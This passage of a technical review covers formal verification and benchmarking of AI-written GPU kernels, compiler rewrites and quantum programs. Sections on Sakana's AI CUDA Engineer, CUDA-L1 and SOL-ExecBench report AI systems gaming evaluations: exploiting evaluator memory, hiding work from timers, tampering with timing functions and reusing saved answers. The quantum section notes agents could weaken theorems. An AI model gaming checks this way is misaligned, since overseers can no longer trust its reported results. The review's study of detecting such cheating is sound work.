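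This rewrite is safe only when it replaces the flagged expression with x. When x is 200, the flagged expression has no reliable result, so the compiler may replace it with anything, including x. Replacing x with the flagged expression would turn a defined value into poison. Compiler developers therefore usually prove refinement instead of strict equivalence. The new code must match the old code wherever the old code has a defined result, and can produce any result elsewhere.

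### Volta compares kernels as formulas

Volta, a tool that Driscoll and colleagues first released in November 2025, compares two GPU kernels by running both on symbols instead of numbers. If a plain softmax kernel receives a list of two symbols, x₁ and x₂, its first output is the formula

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂)

A faster version, used in the FlashAttention kernels that many language models rely on, goes through the list once and subtracts the largest number so far from each exponent. If M is the larger of x₁ and x₂, its first output is

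e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns the second formula into the first, so the two kernels agree for every pair of real numbers.

Real kernels run many threads at once, in an unpredictable order. Volta runs them one at a time, each until it reaches a barrier, and records the memory locations each one reads and writes. If one thread writes to a location that another uses, with no barrier between the two accesses, Volta reports a data race, an error that can make the result depend on which thread gets there first. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order produces no race and no deadlock, every other order leads to the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

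To compare the formulas, Volta rearranges them into sums of terms of the form p × e^h, where p and h are polynomials in the inputs. It then combines terms whose exponents differ only by a constant. The resulting sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Roughly, one of the exponentials eventually outgrows the others as the inputs grow, so the other terms can't cancel it and its p must be zero. The same argument applies to the remaining terms. Volta therefore only has to compare coefficients. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, failed to verify three FlashAttention kernels that Volta verified.

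Volta verified four kernels written by language models. One was a convolution, an operation common in image processing, that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version and took about 46 seconds to verify. The other three were matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often proposals survive verification. While working on the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that a kernel can read past the end of an array in shared memory without crashing. On the GPUs they tried, such reads return zeros, so tests pass, but nothing guarantees that future GPUs will do the same. Volta reports these reads as errors.

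Volta works only if the array sizes and the number of threads are fixed, and if neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on the data. This rules out sorting, for example. Both kernels must also divide the output among blocks of threads in the same way, and Volta cannot handle square roots.

More worryingly, Driscoll and colleagues checked only the first block of each kernel and assumed that the others behave the same way. The convolution divides 302,500 output positions into groups of 128, which leaves 36 for the last group. If the kernel handled those 36 incorrectly, checking the first block would not reveal the error.

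### Checking every output can take years

DIRIGO, a University of Pennsylvania system described in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026), compares AI-written kernels directly with the PyTorch code they replace. It picks one number in the output and traces back to all the inputs that can affect it. A solver then searches for input values that would make the two programs produce different values at that point. This checks a single output for every input, unlike an ordinary test, which runs both programs on one input and compares all their outputs.

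For example, it found a kernel whose loop stopped one step early, so each sum covered only half of its numbers. The program then applied GELU, which turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero. With KernelBench's random inputs, the full sums and the half sums were both strongly negative, so the original and optimised programs gave nearly the same output. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, below the tolerance of 0.01.

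Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's public collection, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests.

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every output checked (at least five) | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Used features that DIRIGO does not support | 1,872 | 26.8% |

Of the 3,941 kernels that got a verdict, 600 (15%) were faulty, but the collection contains many near-copies, and the faulty kernels come from 68 tasks. 226 of them compute the wrong result, and for each of these Biberstein and colleagues ran the real programs on an input that shows the difference. The other 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for instance through data races or reads outside an array. Some of those may never give a wrong answer on current hardware, so a user might tolerate them.

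Finding a fault is much faster than proving that there is none. DIRIGO found 97.3% of the 600 faults within two minutes. It detects the rule violations while converting the kernels into formulas, which usually takes seconds and happens before it compares any outputs. It found 218 of the 226 wrong computations at the first output it checked, because most of them affect nearly every output. This result partly reflects how DIRIGO works, since it is most likely to miss faults that affect only a few outputs.

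A full equivalence proof requires checking every output, and there may be millions. To estimate how long this would take, Biberstein and colleagues measured DIRIGO's speed for two minutes on each kernel in which it had found no fault, using 40 processor threads, and extrapolated. They projected that 58% of these kernels would take less than an hour and that the slowest would take 61,440 hours, or about seven years. A full check was passed by 1,646 kernels, 24% of the original 6,988. These proofs treat floating-point numbers as exact, so they don't account for rounding.

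### LARK and its agent-written proofs

Induction can prove that a loop works without checking every output. It is enough to show that the loop starts correctly and that each round preserves what the earlier rounds achieved. However, somebody has to write this proof for each kernel. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a five-step system that uses language models to write these proofs.

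1. Experts write and check a machine model in Lean, once for each GPU language. It describes memory, threads and every supported instruction. The team also compares each instruction's definition with the behaviour of a real GPU on random inputs.
2. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean. It then converts the translation back into code and confirms that the result matches the original text exactly. If it meets an unsupported instruction, it rejects the kernel.
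3. Lean checks a proof that the kernel has no data races. The machine model runs threads one after another while a GPU runs them together, and the two are sure to agree only if no thread uses data that another is changing.
4. An agent divides the kernel into segments, for instance by turning 16 repetitions of the same instructions into a loop with a counter. It then proves that the segmented version does the same as the original.
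5. Agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program computes. If Lean finds an error, the agent sees the message and tries again.

Because the agents can't change the theorem, a mistake by an agent in the last two steps makes the proof fail instead of producing a false proof. This doesn't protect against errors in the Lean description of the PyTorch program, which an agent also writes. The team tests that description against PyTorch but cannot prove it correct.

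In one of the paper's examples, a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines lacks a single barrier, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test if the read happens to finish first, but LARK's race check rejects the kernel and identifies the two threads that clash.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tried LARK on five fused kernels, which combine several operations, and on 12 simple kernels in three GPU languages: CUDA, PTX (the lower-level code that CUDA compiles to) and AMD's HIP.

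| Model that wrote the proofs | Simple, PTX | Simple, CUDA | Simple, HIP | Fused, PTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | Not tried |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tried |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | 5 of 5 |

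These figures measure how well the models can prove kernels correct, not how often AI-written kernels are correct. Every model worked on the same kernels, which had already passed numerical tests. On the simple kernels, the four models completed 66 of 144 proofs. The rest failed because the agent gave up or reached its limit on attempts or spending, so a failed proof is only weak evidence that a kernel is wrong.

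The proofs also take a lot of compute. GLM 5.3 used about 315 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens for each simple PTX kernel it verified. Opus 5.5 used about 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens for each fused kernel. This may be worthwhile for a kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs for months, but probably not for each of a thousand candidates in a search.

To test whether LARK would accept a bad kernel, the team took kernels that LARK had verified and made 42 small harmful changes, such as removing a barrier or altering a loop's limit. LARK rejected all 42. In 18 cases, the reason given came from a language model's analysis of why the proof had failed. A wrong analysis could not have led LARK to accept the kernel, because acceptance always requires a complete proof.

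LARK also verified 9 of 10 kernels from open-source projects that run or train language models. The tenth, a softmax kernel from Karpathy's llm.c, has a real data race. In its last pass, one thread reads a number that another may be changing at the same time. The kernel then discards that number, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs could not detect it. The team adapted all ten kernels before checking them, so the theorems apply to the adapted versions. Nine of the adaptations changed the kernel's meaning slightly, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit.

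LARK's guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic, so the team relies on ordinary tests to check rounding, overflow and the order of additions. The guarantee also mostly excludes infinities and NaNs, the most common source of failures in the audit of tested kernels. The machine model has unlimited memory, so a verified kernel could still write outside the space that the real program has reserved. LARK rejects kernels that use asynchronous operations or bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and these include many of the fastest recent kernels.

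Agents can write much longer proofs than these. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The agents were checking existing software, not optimising it, but the result suggests that proof length is becoming less of an obstacle.

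### Valid compiler rewrites that save nothing

A correct rewrite may still be useless. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both correctness and benefit for small rewrite rules in LLVM, like the one that replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x. They chose 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had merged since September 2025 in response to reports of missed optimisations. For each one, an agent received the code from before the improvement, the original report and parts of LLVM's contributor guide. Four models each made three attempts at every task, for a total of 228 attempts.

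The team then altered the developers' test programs to produce up to 1,000 new ones per task, and ran the patched compilers on them. Alive2, an automatic prover, checked that each result was a refinement of the input. Another tool estimated how many processor cycles and basic operations each version would need. Xu and colleagues call a result valid if it is correct and not estimated to be slower than the unoptimised program.

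| Author of the patch | Test programs with a valid result | Test programs made faster | Attempts valid on every test program | Attempts also never worse than the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 98.4% | 16.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% | 68% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT 5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% | 54% | 19% |

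The last two columns leave out test programs on which the human patch was itself invalid.

The agents look almost as reliable as the developers when failures are counted per test program, but much less reliable when they are counted per patch. Since a compiler processes a vast range of code, one bad case in a thousand can matter. The types of error also differed. Of the 288 invalid results from human patches, 287 were only slower, one came from a compiler that did not converge on a result, and none was incorrect. GPT 5.4 mini produced incorrect code on 7 of the 19 tasks, GPT 5.4 on 5, Gemini 3 Flash on 4 and Sonnet 4.6 on none.

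Three of the four models sped up only about half as many programs as the developers did, mainly because the models' rules were too narrow. Each model wrote rules that were too narrow on 9 to 13 of the 19 tasks. For example, one report concerned a program that shifts the number 4, or 100 in binary, to the right by x places and keeps the last digit. That digit is 1 only if x is 2, so the compiler can replace both operations with the test x = 2. The developers' patch covers every power of two and both kinds of right shift. It also covers numbers such as 15, or 1111 in binary, for which the last digit is 1 whenever x is less than 4. A patch from OpenAI's Codex handles only powers of two and one kind of shift. It leaves other programs unchanged, which counts as valid but saves no time.

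A correct rule can also make the program do more work. In the same example, the test x = 2 makes the shift unnecessary only if nothing else uses the shifted number. Otherwise the compiler has to keep the shift, and the new comparison takes more computation than the operation it replaced. LLVM's rules often prevent this by checking that a value has only one use. Each model got this check wrong on 4 to 6 tasks, and the developers' own patch for the shift example also lacks the check.

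A new rule's position among the existing ones also matters. An agent sometimes placed its rule before an older one that would have simplified the program further, so the better rule never ran. Two rules can undo each other's changes indefinitely, which hangs the compiler.

LLVM's own tests missed some of these problems and rejected some good patches. In one task, the compiler had to rewrite the sum of eight copies of x as 8 × x. If x is a single bit, the arithmetic wraps at 2, so the answer is always 0. Some agents' patches returned 0, but the test rejected them because it compared the text of the output with a longer calculation that counts bits. Xu and colleagues later proposed giving the new rule priority, as those patches did, and LLVM merged the change.

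The performance figures are estimates for one family of processors, and the test programs are not a sample of real software, so 16.4% does not predict how often these rules would help users. The comparison between agents and developers is more reliable because both were evaluated on the same programs. The four models are older than those in the LARK experiments, and newer models may do better.

### Quantum programs that nobody can run

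A proof is the only way to check some programs. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and an ordinary computer that simulates n of them generally has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty qubits require about a quadrillion numbers, and many useful quantum programs would need hundreds or thousands of qubits. Existing quantum processors are also too small to run such programs, so nobody can test them on either kind of machine.

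*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, November 2026) reports that teams of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 agents found more efficient quantum programs and proved them correct. For each problem, a researcher writes a Lean file that describes the task and leaves blanks for the agents to fill in with the program, its resource use and the proofs. The agents could cheat by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient assumption, so a separate verifier compares each submission with a frozen copy of the original file.

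Unlike the GPU proofs, these proofs cover resource use as well as correctness. For most of the problems, the measure of resource use is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290x |
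| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8x |
| Behaviour of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22x |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49x |

The agents also improved a quantum method for searching a list with several queries at once. In the best case, the improved method needs 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than earlier methods.

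Most of the 290x cost reduction came from a search that did not need proofs. Unlike the other problems, arcsine can be computed with a restricted set of quantum operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. The agents first searched within that set, where each check took seconds, and reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the earlier program's cost. They then used Lean to search without the restriction, which lowered the cost by another 11%.

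The fusion result relies more on physics. The earlier program allowed for every state the qubits could represent, including ones electrons can never be in. The agents' version moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where at most two can share a point. This cuts the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The new program also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, and together these changes account for nearly all of the 11.8x improvement.

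These figures cover the best verified program for each problem, so they do not show how often attempts succeeded. The agents recorded both successes and dead ends in a shared wiki, and new teams could start from the best program so far.

Even with these optimisations, the scientific programs are not yet practical. Shirobokov and colleagues write that many promising applications need between a billion and a quadrillion operations, while early error-corrected machines should be able to run about a million. The optimised fusion program needs about 100 billion T gates per run (its product of qubits and T gates divided by its number of qubits), and the full calculation takes 500 runs. The enzyme program now needs 333 qubits instead of 481, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, but it still needs over a billion T gates. The arcsine routine needs only 3,698 T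 gates, but it is a building block for larger programs, not an application.

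## Whether a measured speedup is real

A reported speedup can mislead in four ways. Random variation can look like a gain, the baseline may be slower than the software people actually use, and the timing code may miss some of the work. The speedup can also be real but apply to a part of the program that accounts for little of its running time.

### Noise and biased set-ups

Running times vary because processors change their clock speed, other programs compete for memory, and caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) may or may not hold the right data when a run starts. Suppose a baseline averages 100 milliseconds and a new version averages 98, and that runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. After n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

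3 × √(2/n) milliseconds

With five runs each of the old and new versions, the 95% confidence interval for the time saved is −2.4 to 6.4 milliseconds, so the new version could easily be slower. With 50 runs of each, the interval is 0.8 to 3.2, which makes a real gain very likely. A team that decides in advance not to accept extra code for a saving of less than 1 millisecond needs about 100 runs of each, which narrow the interval to 1.2 to 2.8.

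Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout argued for intervals of this kind in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (2007). They showed that common habits, such as reporting only the best of several runs, could lead to wrong conclusions about which Java system was faster.

The order of the runs matters too. If a machine heats up and slows down by 3% during a test, and all the baseline runs come first, a real 2% gain will look like a loss. Alternating between the two versions spreads the slowdown over both.

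More runs do not remove a bias that every run shares. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan, Hauswirth and Sweeney varied two things that should make no difference: the total size of the environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to every program, and the order in which the build process joined the compiled files. Both can move a program's code or data to different places in memory, and the effect was large enough to change whether a compiler's stronger optimisation setting seemed to help or hurt. The remedy is to repeat the whole comparison under many randomly varied set-ups.

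GPU benchmarks try to remove some of this variation by controlling how programs are run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) describes NVIDIA's procedure, which locks each GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz, times one program at a time on it and clears its cache before every run. Each trial consists of 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and the result is the average of three trials.

Poor timing can hide a real speedup or produce a false one. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, three claimed speedups disappeared when the researchers timed the kernels again more carefully. But they also withdrew a real speedup because their timing loop paused between runs and the GPU lowered its clock speed during the pauses.

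### Slow baselines

PyTorch passes much of its work to libraries that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years, so a generated kernel can easily be correct but slower. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI methods for writing kernels on 176 tasks and six types of GPU. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than PyTorch, and the median speedup was only 1.0008x. The four methods that produced any correct kernels still had average speedups between 1.15x and 1.41x, because a few large gains raised the averages.

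The results also depended on the hardware. On NVIDIA's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. Two of the five methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models outperform, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now.

One of the methods, GEAK, repairs its kernels over several rounds. Over these rounds, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.44x. Much of this fall comes from adding newly correct kernels to the average. Those that became correct in the first round of repairs averaged only 1.16x, so they lowered the average even if the others stayed just as fast. One kernel became correct in the last round but ran at 0.076x, about 13 times slower than PyTorch.

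*Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a study of 22 kernels in Triton and TileLang, two languages for GPU programming. A TileLang kernel for LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a list of numbers, passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. The slow kernels of this type mostly had repairable faults, such as adding numbers one after another instead of in parallel. The case shows that a correctness check reveals little about speed, but it doesn't show how often AI systems write such kernels.

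Even a comparison with PyTorch can overstate a speedup, because PyTorch's speed depends on its settings. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply matrices in a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers and runs on much faster circuits. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves TF32 off, so a generated kernel that uses it appears to be a large improvement, even though any PyTorch user could get the same gain with one line of code.

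Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on in the baseline and added the stricter correctness tests described earlier. They counted only each model's fastest correct kernel for each problem. GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, but its geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline alone cut its speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the stricter tests then lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x. On single operations, the stricter tests cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90x.

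The comparison is fair as long as the baseline and the generated kernel use the same settings. Someone who needs full 32-bit precision could reasonably object to a TF32 baseline, but they would also have to reject generated kernels that use TF32.

The 0.88x figure also understates how useful GPT-5.5's kernels are, because users can skip the slow ones. GPT-5.5 beat the faster baseline on 52% of single operations, 65% of combined operations and 32% of whole models. A user who used its kernels in those cases and kept PyTorch for the rest would gain speed overall. However, 28% of its correct kernels increased peak memory use.

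### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to translate PyTorch code into GPU kernels and an evolutionary search to make them faster. The company claimed speedups of 10x to 100x for common operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller typical speedups. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. Only a few operations reached 50x or more.

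Outsiders started checking Sakana AI's kernels immediately and could not confirm the speedups. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reported four days after the announcement that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the apology the company had issued by then. Sakana said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The evaluator had therefore recorded speedups for programs that had not performed the required computation.

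Sakana knew about this kind of risk before the announcement, because it had thrown out some early results in which the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. After the apology, chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*. That is roughly 1.1x to 2x.

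The company made a fuller correction in September 2025 in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49x when tasks with known flaws were left out. Some of the flawed tasks had inefficient baselines, and others produced numbers so small that wrong answers could pass. Kernels that exploited such flaws had reached false speedups of 50x to 120x.

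The same paper introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel on several kinds of input and times it in more than one way. The benchmark also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a model. On these tasks the system achieved speedups of up to 2.5x in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass.

The medians in the original paper fall within Ha's later range, so the correction mostly affected the extreme results that made headlines. It is still unclear how much of the original 1.52x speedup was real, because the September experiments used newer models and a different set of tasks.

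### CUDA-L1

A similar problem came up within months with CUDA-L1, a language model that DeepReinforce trained by rewarding it for fast kernels. The first version of the *CUDA-L1* abstract, from July 2025, gave an average speedup of 17.7x over KernelBench's 250 tasks and a peak of 449x.

A GPU can work on several queues of tasks at once, but the timing code covered only one. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* page explains that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) put work on other queues, so the timer stopped before they had finished. Training rewarded anything that lowered the measured time, so the model could learn to do this without understanding the flaw.

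Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, now report an average of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a peak of 120x. The 82 programs had a huge effect on the first average. If they account for the whole drop, the flaw had added about 44 to the speedup of each one:

(17.7 − 3.12) × 250 / 82 ≈ 44

A reader on the paper's Hugging Face page also objected that some programs contained no new GPU code and only called PyTorch functions, and that others were faster because they switched on PyTorch options that the baseline did not use. The reader tested five problems chosen at random and found speedups below 1.5x after correcting the timing and removing these options. Five problems are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that ordinary settings accounted for part of the gain.

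The developers fixed the timing and added stronger baselines. The current version reports an average speedup of 2.77x over torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, and 2.81x over a baseline that uses CUDA graphs, a built-in way to launch many GPU operations together.

### Measuring against the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, compares kernels with what the hardware can physically do as well as with existing software. It has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. For each problem, a program counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes of data that have to move, and calculates the shortest possible running time on NVIDIA's B200 GPU:

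T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / peak memory speed)

The score then combines this limit with the baseline's time and the kernel's time:

score = (T_baseline − T_limit) / ((T_kernel − T_limit) + (T_baseline − T_limit))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose a kernel cuts the time from 100 microseconds to 60, a speedup of 1.67x. If the limit is 50 microseconds, the kernel scores 0.83 and has little left to gain. If the limit is 5 microseconds, it scores 0.63, because a much faster kernel may be possible.

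The limit also helps expose false speedups. If a kernel seems to run faster than the limit, either the limit or the measurement is probably wrong, so NVIDIA treats the result as a reason to inspect the kernel. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes a kernel with a recorded speedup of 283x that had written only 0.3% of its output. The researchers caught it only because the recorded speed would have required faster memory than the GPU has.

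Such checks matter because AI agents sometimes cheat. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions from NVIDIA's own agents for this, or 14.5% of the total, which includes only the cheating that NVIDIA detected. The largest group, 259, did arithmetic at lower precision than the task required. These kernels may really have been faster, but they were doing an easier job. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer, and 67 reused saved answers during the timed runs.

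The agents' best valid solutions had a median score of 0.732, on a scale where ordinary PyTorch code scores 0.5. NVIDIA planned to use these solutions as the baseline for later entries, which makes it harder to score well on the public leaderboard. By 11 November 2026, Amazon's *CompoundingKernel* was first on the three boards it had entered publicly.

| Type of problem | Problems | Average score | Speedup over NVIDIA's baseline (geometric mean) |
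|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04x |
| Combined operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62x |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19x |
| All three | 209 | – | 4.40x |

These speedups are more convincing than the earlier ones because NVIDIA's site did the timing and Amazon's agents never saw the official scores. A few extreme results do not explain the 4.40x average, since the median is 3.78x and only two problems ended up slower than the baseline. But the baseline is all PyTorch code, so the speedups don't show how the agents' kernels compare with kernels written by experts.

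Amazon's result looks very different from GPT-5.5's 0.88x, partly because Amazon ran over a thousand agents at once, while GPT-5.5 had five attempts per problem and no feedback. The tasks also differ, as many of NVIDIA's problems combine operations or use low-precision formats in ways that existing libraries do not yet cover on the B200. On plain matrix multiplication, where the libraries are strongest, Amazon's kernels are among the furthest from the hardware limit.

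Even with careful timing, the choice of baseline can more than double the measured speedup. On Amazon's GPUs, the kernels were 11.2x faster than torch.compile, while NVIDIA's site listed a 4.47x speedup over NVIDIA's baseline for the same kernels on the same date. Amazon attributes a factor of about 1.19 to its GPUs' higher clock speed and about 2.11 to torch.compile being slower than NVIDIA's baseline. Together, these factors explain the gap (4.47 × 1.19 × 2.11 ≈ 11.2).

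### Amdahl's law

A large speedup in one part of a program may barely affect the whole. Suppose a program takes 1 unit of time, and a part that accounts for a share s of that time becomes k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the improved part takes s/k, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The overall speedup from making one part of a program faster is limited by that part's share of the running time. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a part takes 10% of the time and becomes twice as fast, the new total is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the overall speedup is 1/0.95, or about 1.05x. If that part took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.11x. Making a kernel 100x faster can therefore save less time than a 1.2x speedup in a part that takes most of the time.

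### How much of a model's running time kernels can reach

Applying Amdahl's law to AI-written kernels requires knowing how much of a real model's running time they could improve. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, from September 2026, measured this for seven workloads on A100 GPUs. It counted matrix multiplications, convolutions and FlashAttention as already optimal, because tuned libraries handle them, and simpler operations, such as softmax, sums and table lookups, as improvable. The last column below applies the law to the improvable share of each workload's running time.

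| Workload | Share of time within reach | Overall speedup if that part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.10x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in training | 16.1% | 1.19x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 1.20x |
| Recommendation model, in training | 41.9% | 1.72x |
| Image model, in use | 46.1% | 1.86x |
| Image model, in training | 55.3% | 2.24x |
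| Recommendation model, in use | 58.2% | 2.39x |

Large language models have the least to gain because most of their running time goes to matrix multiplication. In the largest model, four library kernels for matrix multiplication took 82.8% of the running time.

Realistic gains are far below these ceilings. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. It produced correct kernels for 91% of the tasks and verified speedups for 22 of them (39%), with a median of 1.235x. If the same results held for the operations within reach, the kernels would save about 7.5% of that part of the running time:

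0.393 × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 0.075

For the three language-model workloads, this comes to between 0.7% and 1.3% of total time. The study's summary gives a similar figure of roughly 1%, but its results table gives 1.3% to 2.5%. The table's figures are higher because GPT-5.6's results on recommendation tasks, which include a slightly higher success rate and a much larger median speedup, are applied to the language-model workloads too.

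The researchers wrote 12 new tasks based on recommendation models. GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on 5 of them, with a median speedup of 1.552x. The best result, 6.9x, came from doing eight table lookups in one kernel instead of eight. From these figures, the researchers project that a recommendation model in use would run in 8.6% less time.

This projection averages two very different outcomes. A single lookup kernel takes 37.4% of the model's time. If AI makes that kernel 1.552x faster, that alone saves about 13% of the total. If AI fails to improve it, the same success rate on everything else within reach saves only about 3%. A developer can find out which outcome applies by testing a kernel for that one operation before working on the others.

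The shares within reach may be too low, because the study assumes that AI cannot improve the library operations. Its own results include verified speedups on three convolutions, which it had classed as already optimal. GPT-5.6 also wrote a faster version of a matrix multiplication whose output is always half zeros, by skipping the half that PyTorch calculates and then discards. The shares also come from only one batch size and one input shape per workload, and would change with other sizes.

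Amazon has not yet tested its kernels inside a complete system for running models. It plans to, and expects a smaller speedup than on the individual kernels because such systems already use tuned libraries.

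## How AI optimisations compare with those of expert engineers

Most of the speedups in the last section are measured against standard software, so they show little about how an expert would have done on the same task. To find out, researchers take programs that engineers have already made faster and have an AI agent attempt the same job. In 2025 agents rarely matched the engineers. In 2026 an agent working with a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, matched them on 74% of one set of tasks and 39% of a harder set. Agents that have to organise their own measurements still do much worse.

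### Replaying an expert's change

These benchmarks start from a commit, or saved change, in which a developer made a real project faster. The agent receives the code as it was just before that commit, usually with a script that runs slowly, and tries to speed it up. The researchers then check the agent's version with tests and time it against the original and the expert's version. The result is the speedup ratio:

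speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

Suppose the script takes 60 seconds. The expert cuts this to 10 seconds, a speedup of 6x, and the agent cuts it to 20 seconds, a speedup of 3x. The ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's is 3/6 = 0.5. An agent that changes nothing has a speedup of 1x and a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17, so a low ratio can mean no improvement.

Three benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2025. GSO (2025) has 102 tasks from 10 projects and counts a task as solved if the agent's code is correct and the ratio is at least 0.95. It times the code on hidden workloads as well as the one the agent sees. SWE-fficiency, by Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas, and averages the ratios. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks and uses the projects' existing unit tests as its workloads.

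The expert's commit is a convenient baseline but not the best an expert could do, because developers often stop once a program is fast enough. Agents given these tasks also know that an improvement exists and which workload it helps. In *Accelerate Bench*, by contrast, agents receive a whole application and have to find opportunities for improvement themselves.

### The first scores and their flaws

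Agents initially solved under 5% of GSO's tasks, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which summarises earlier work. OpenHands (2026), the developer of a widely used open-source coding agent, reports that the best agents at release scored under 0.23 on SWE-fficiency.

The score of 0.23 doesn't mean that agents typically achieved a quarter of the expert's speedup. SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean, which very low values dominate, and it scores an incorrect program as if the agent had changed nothing. If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks but breaks a tenth, on which the expert achieved 100x, its score is

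10 / (9 × 1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 0.09

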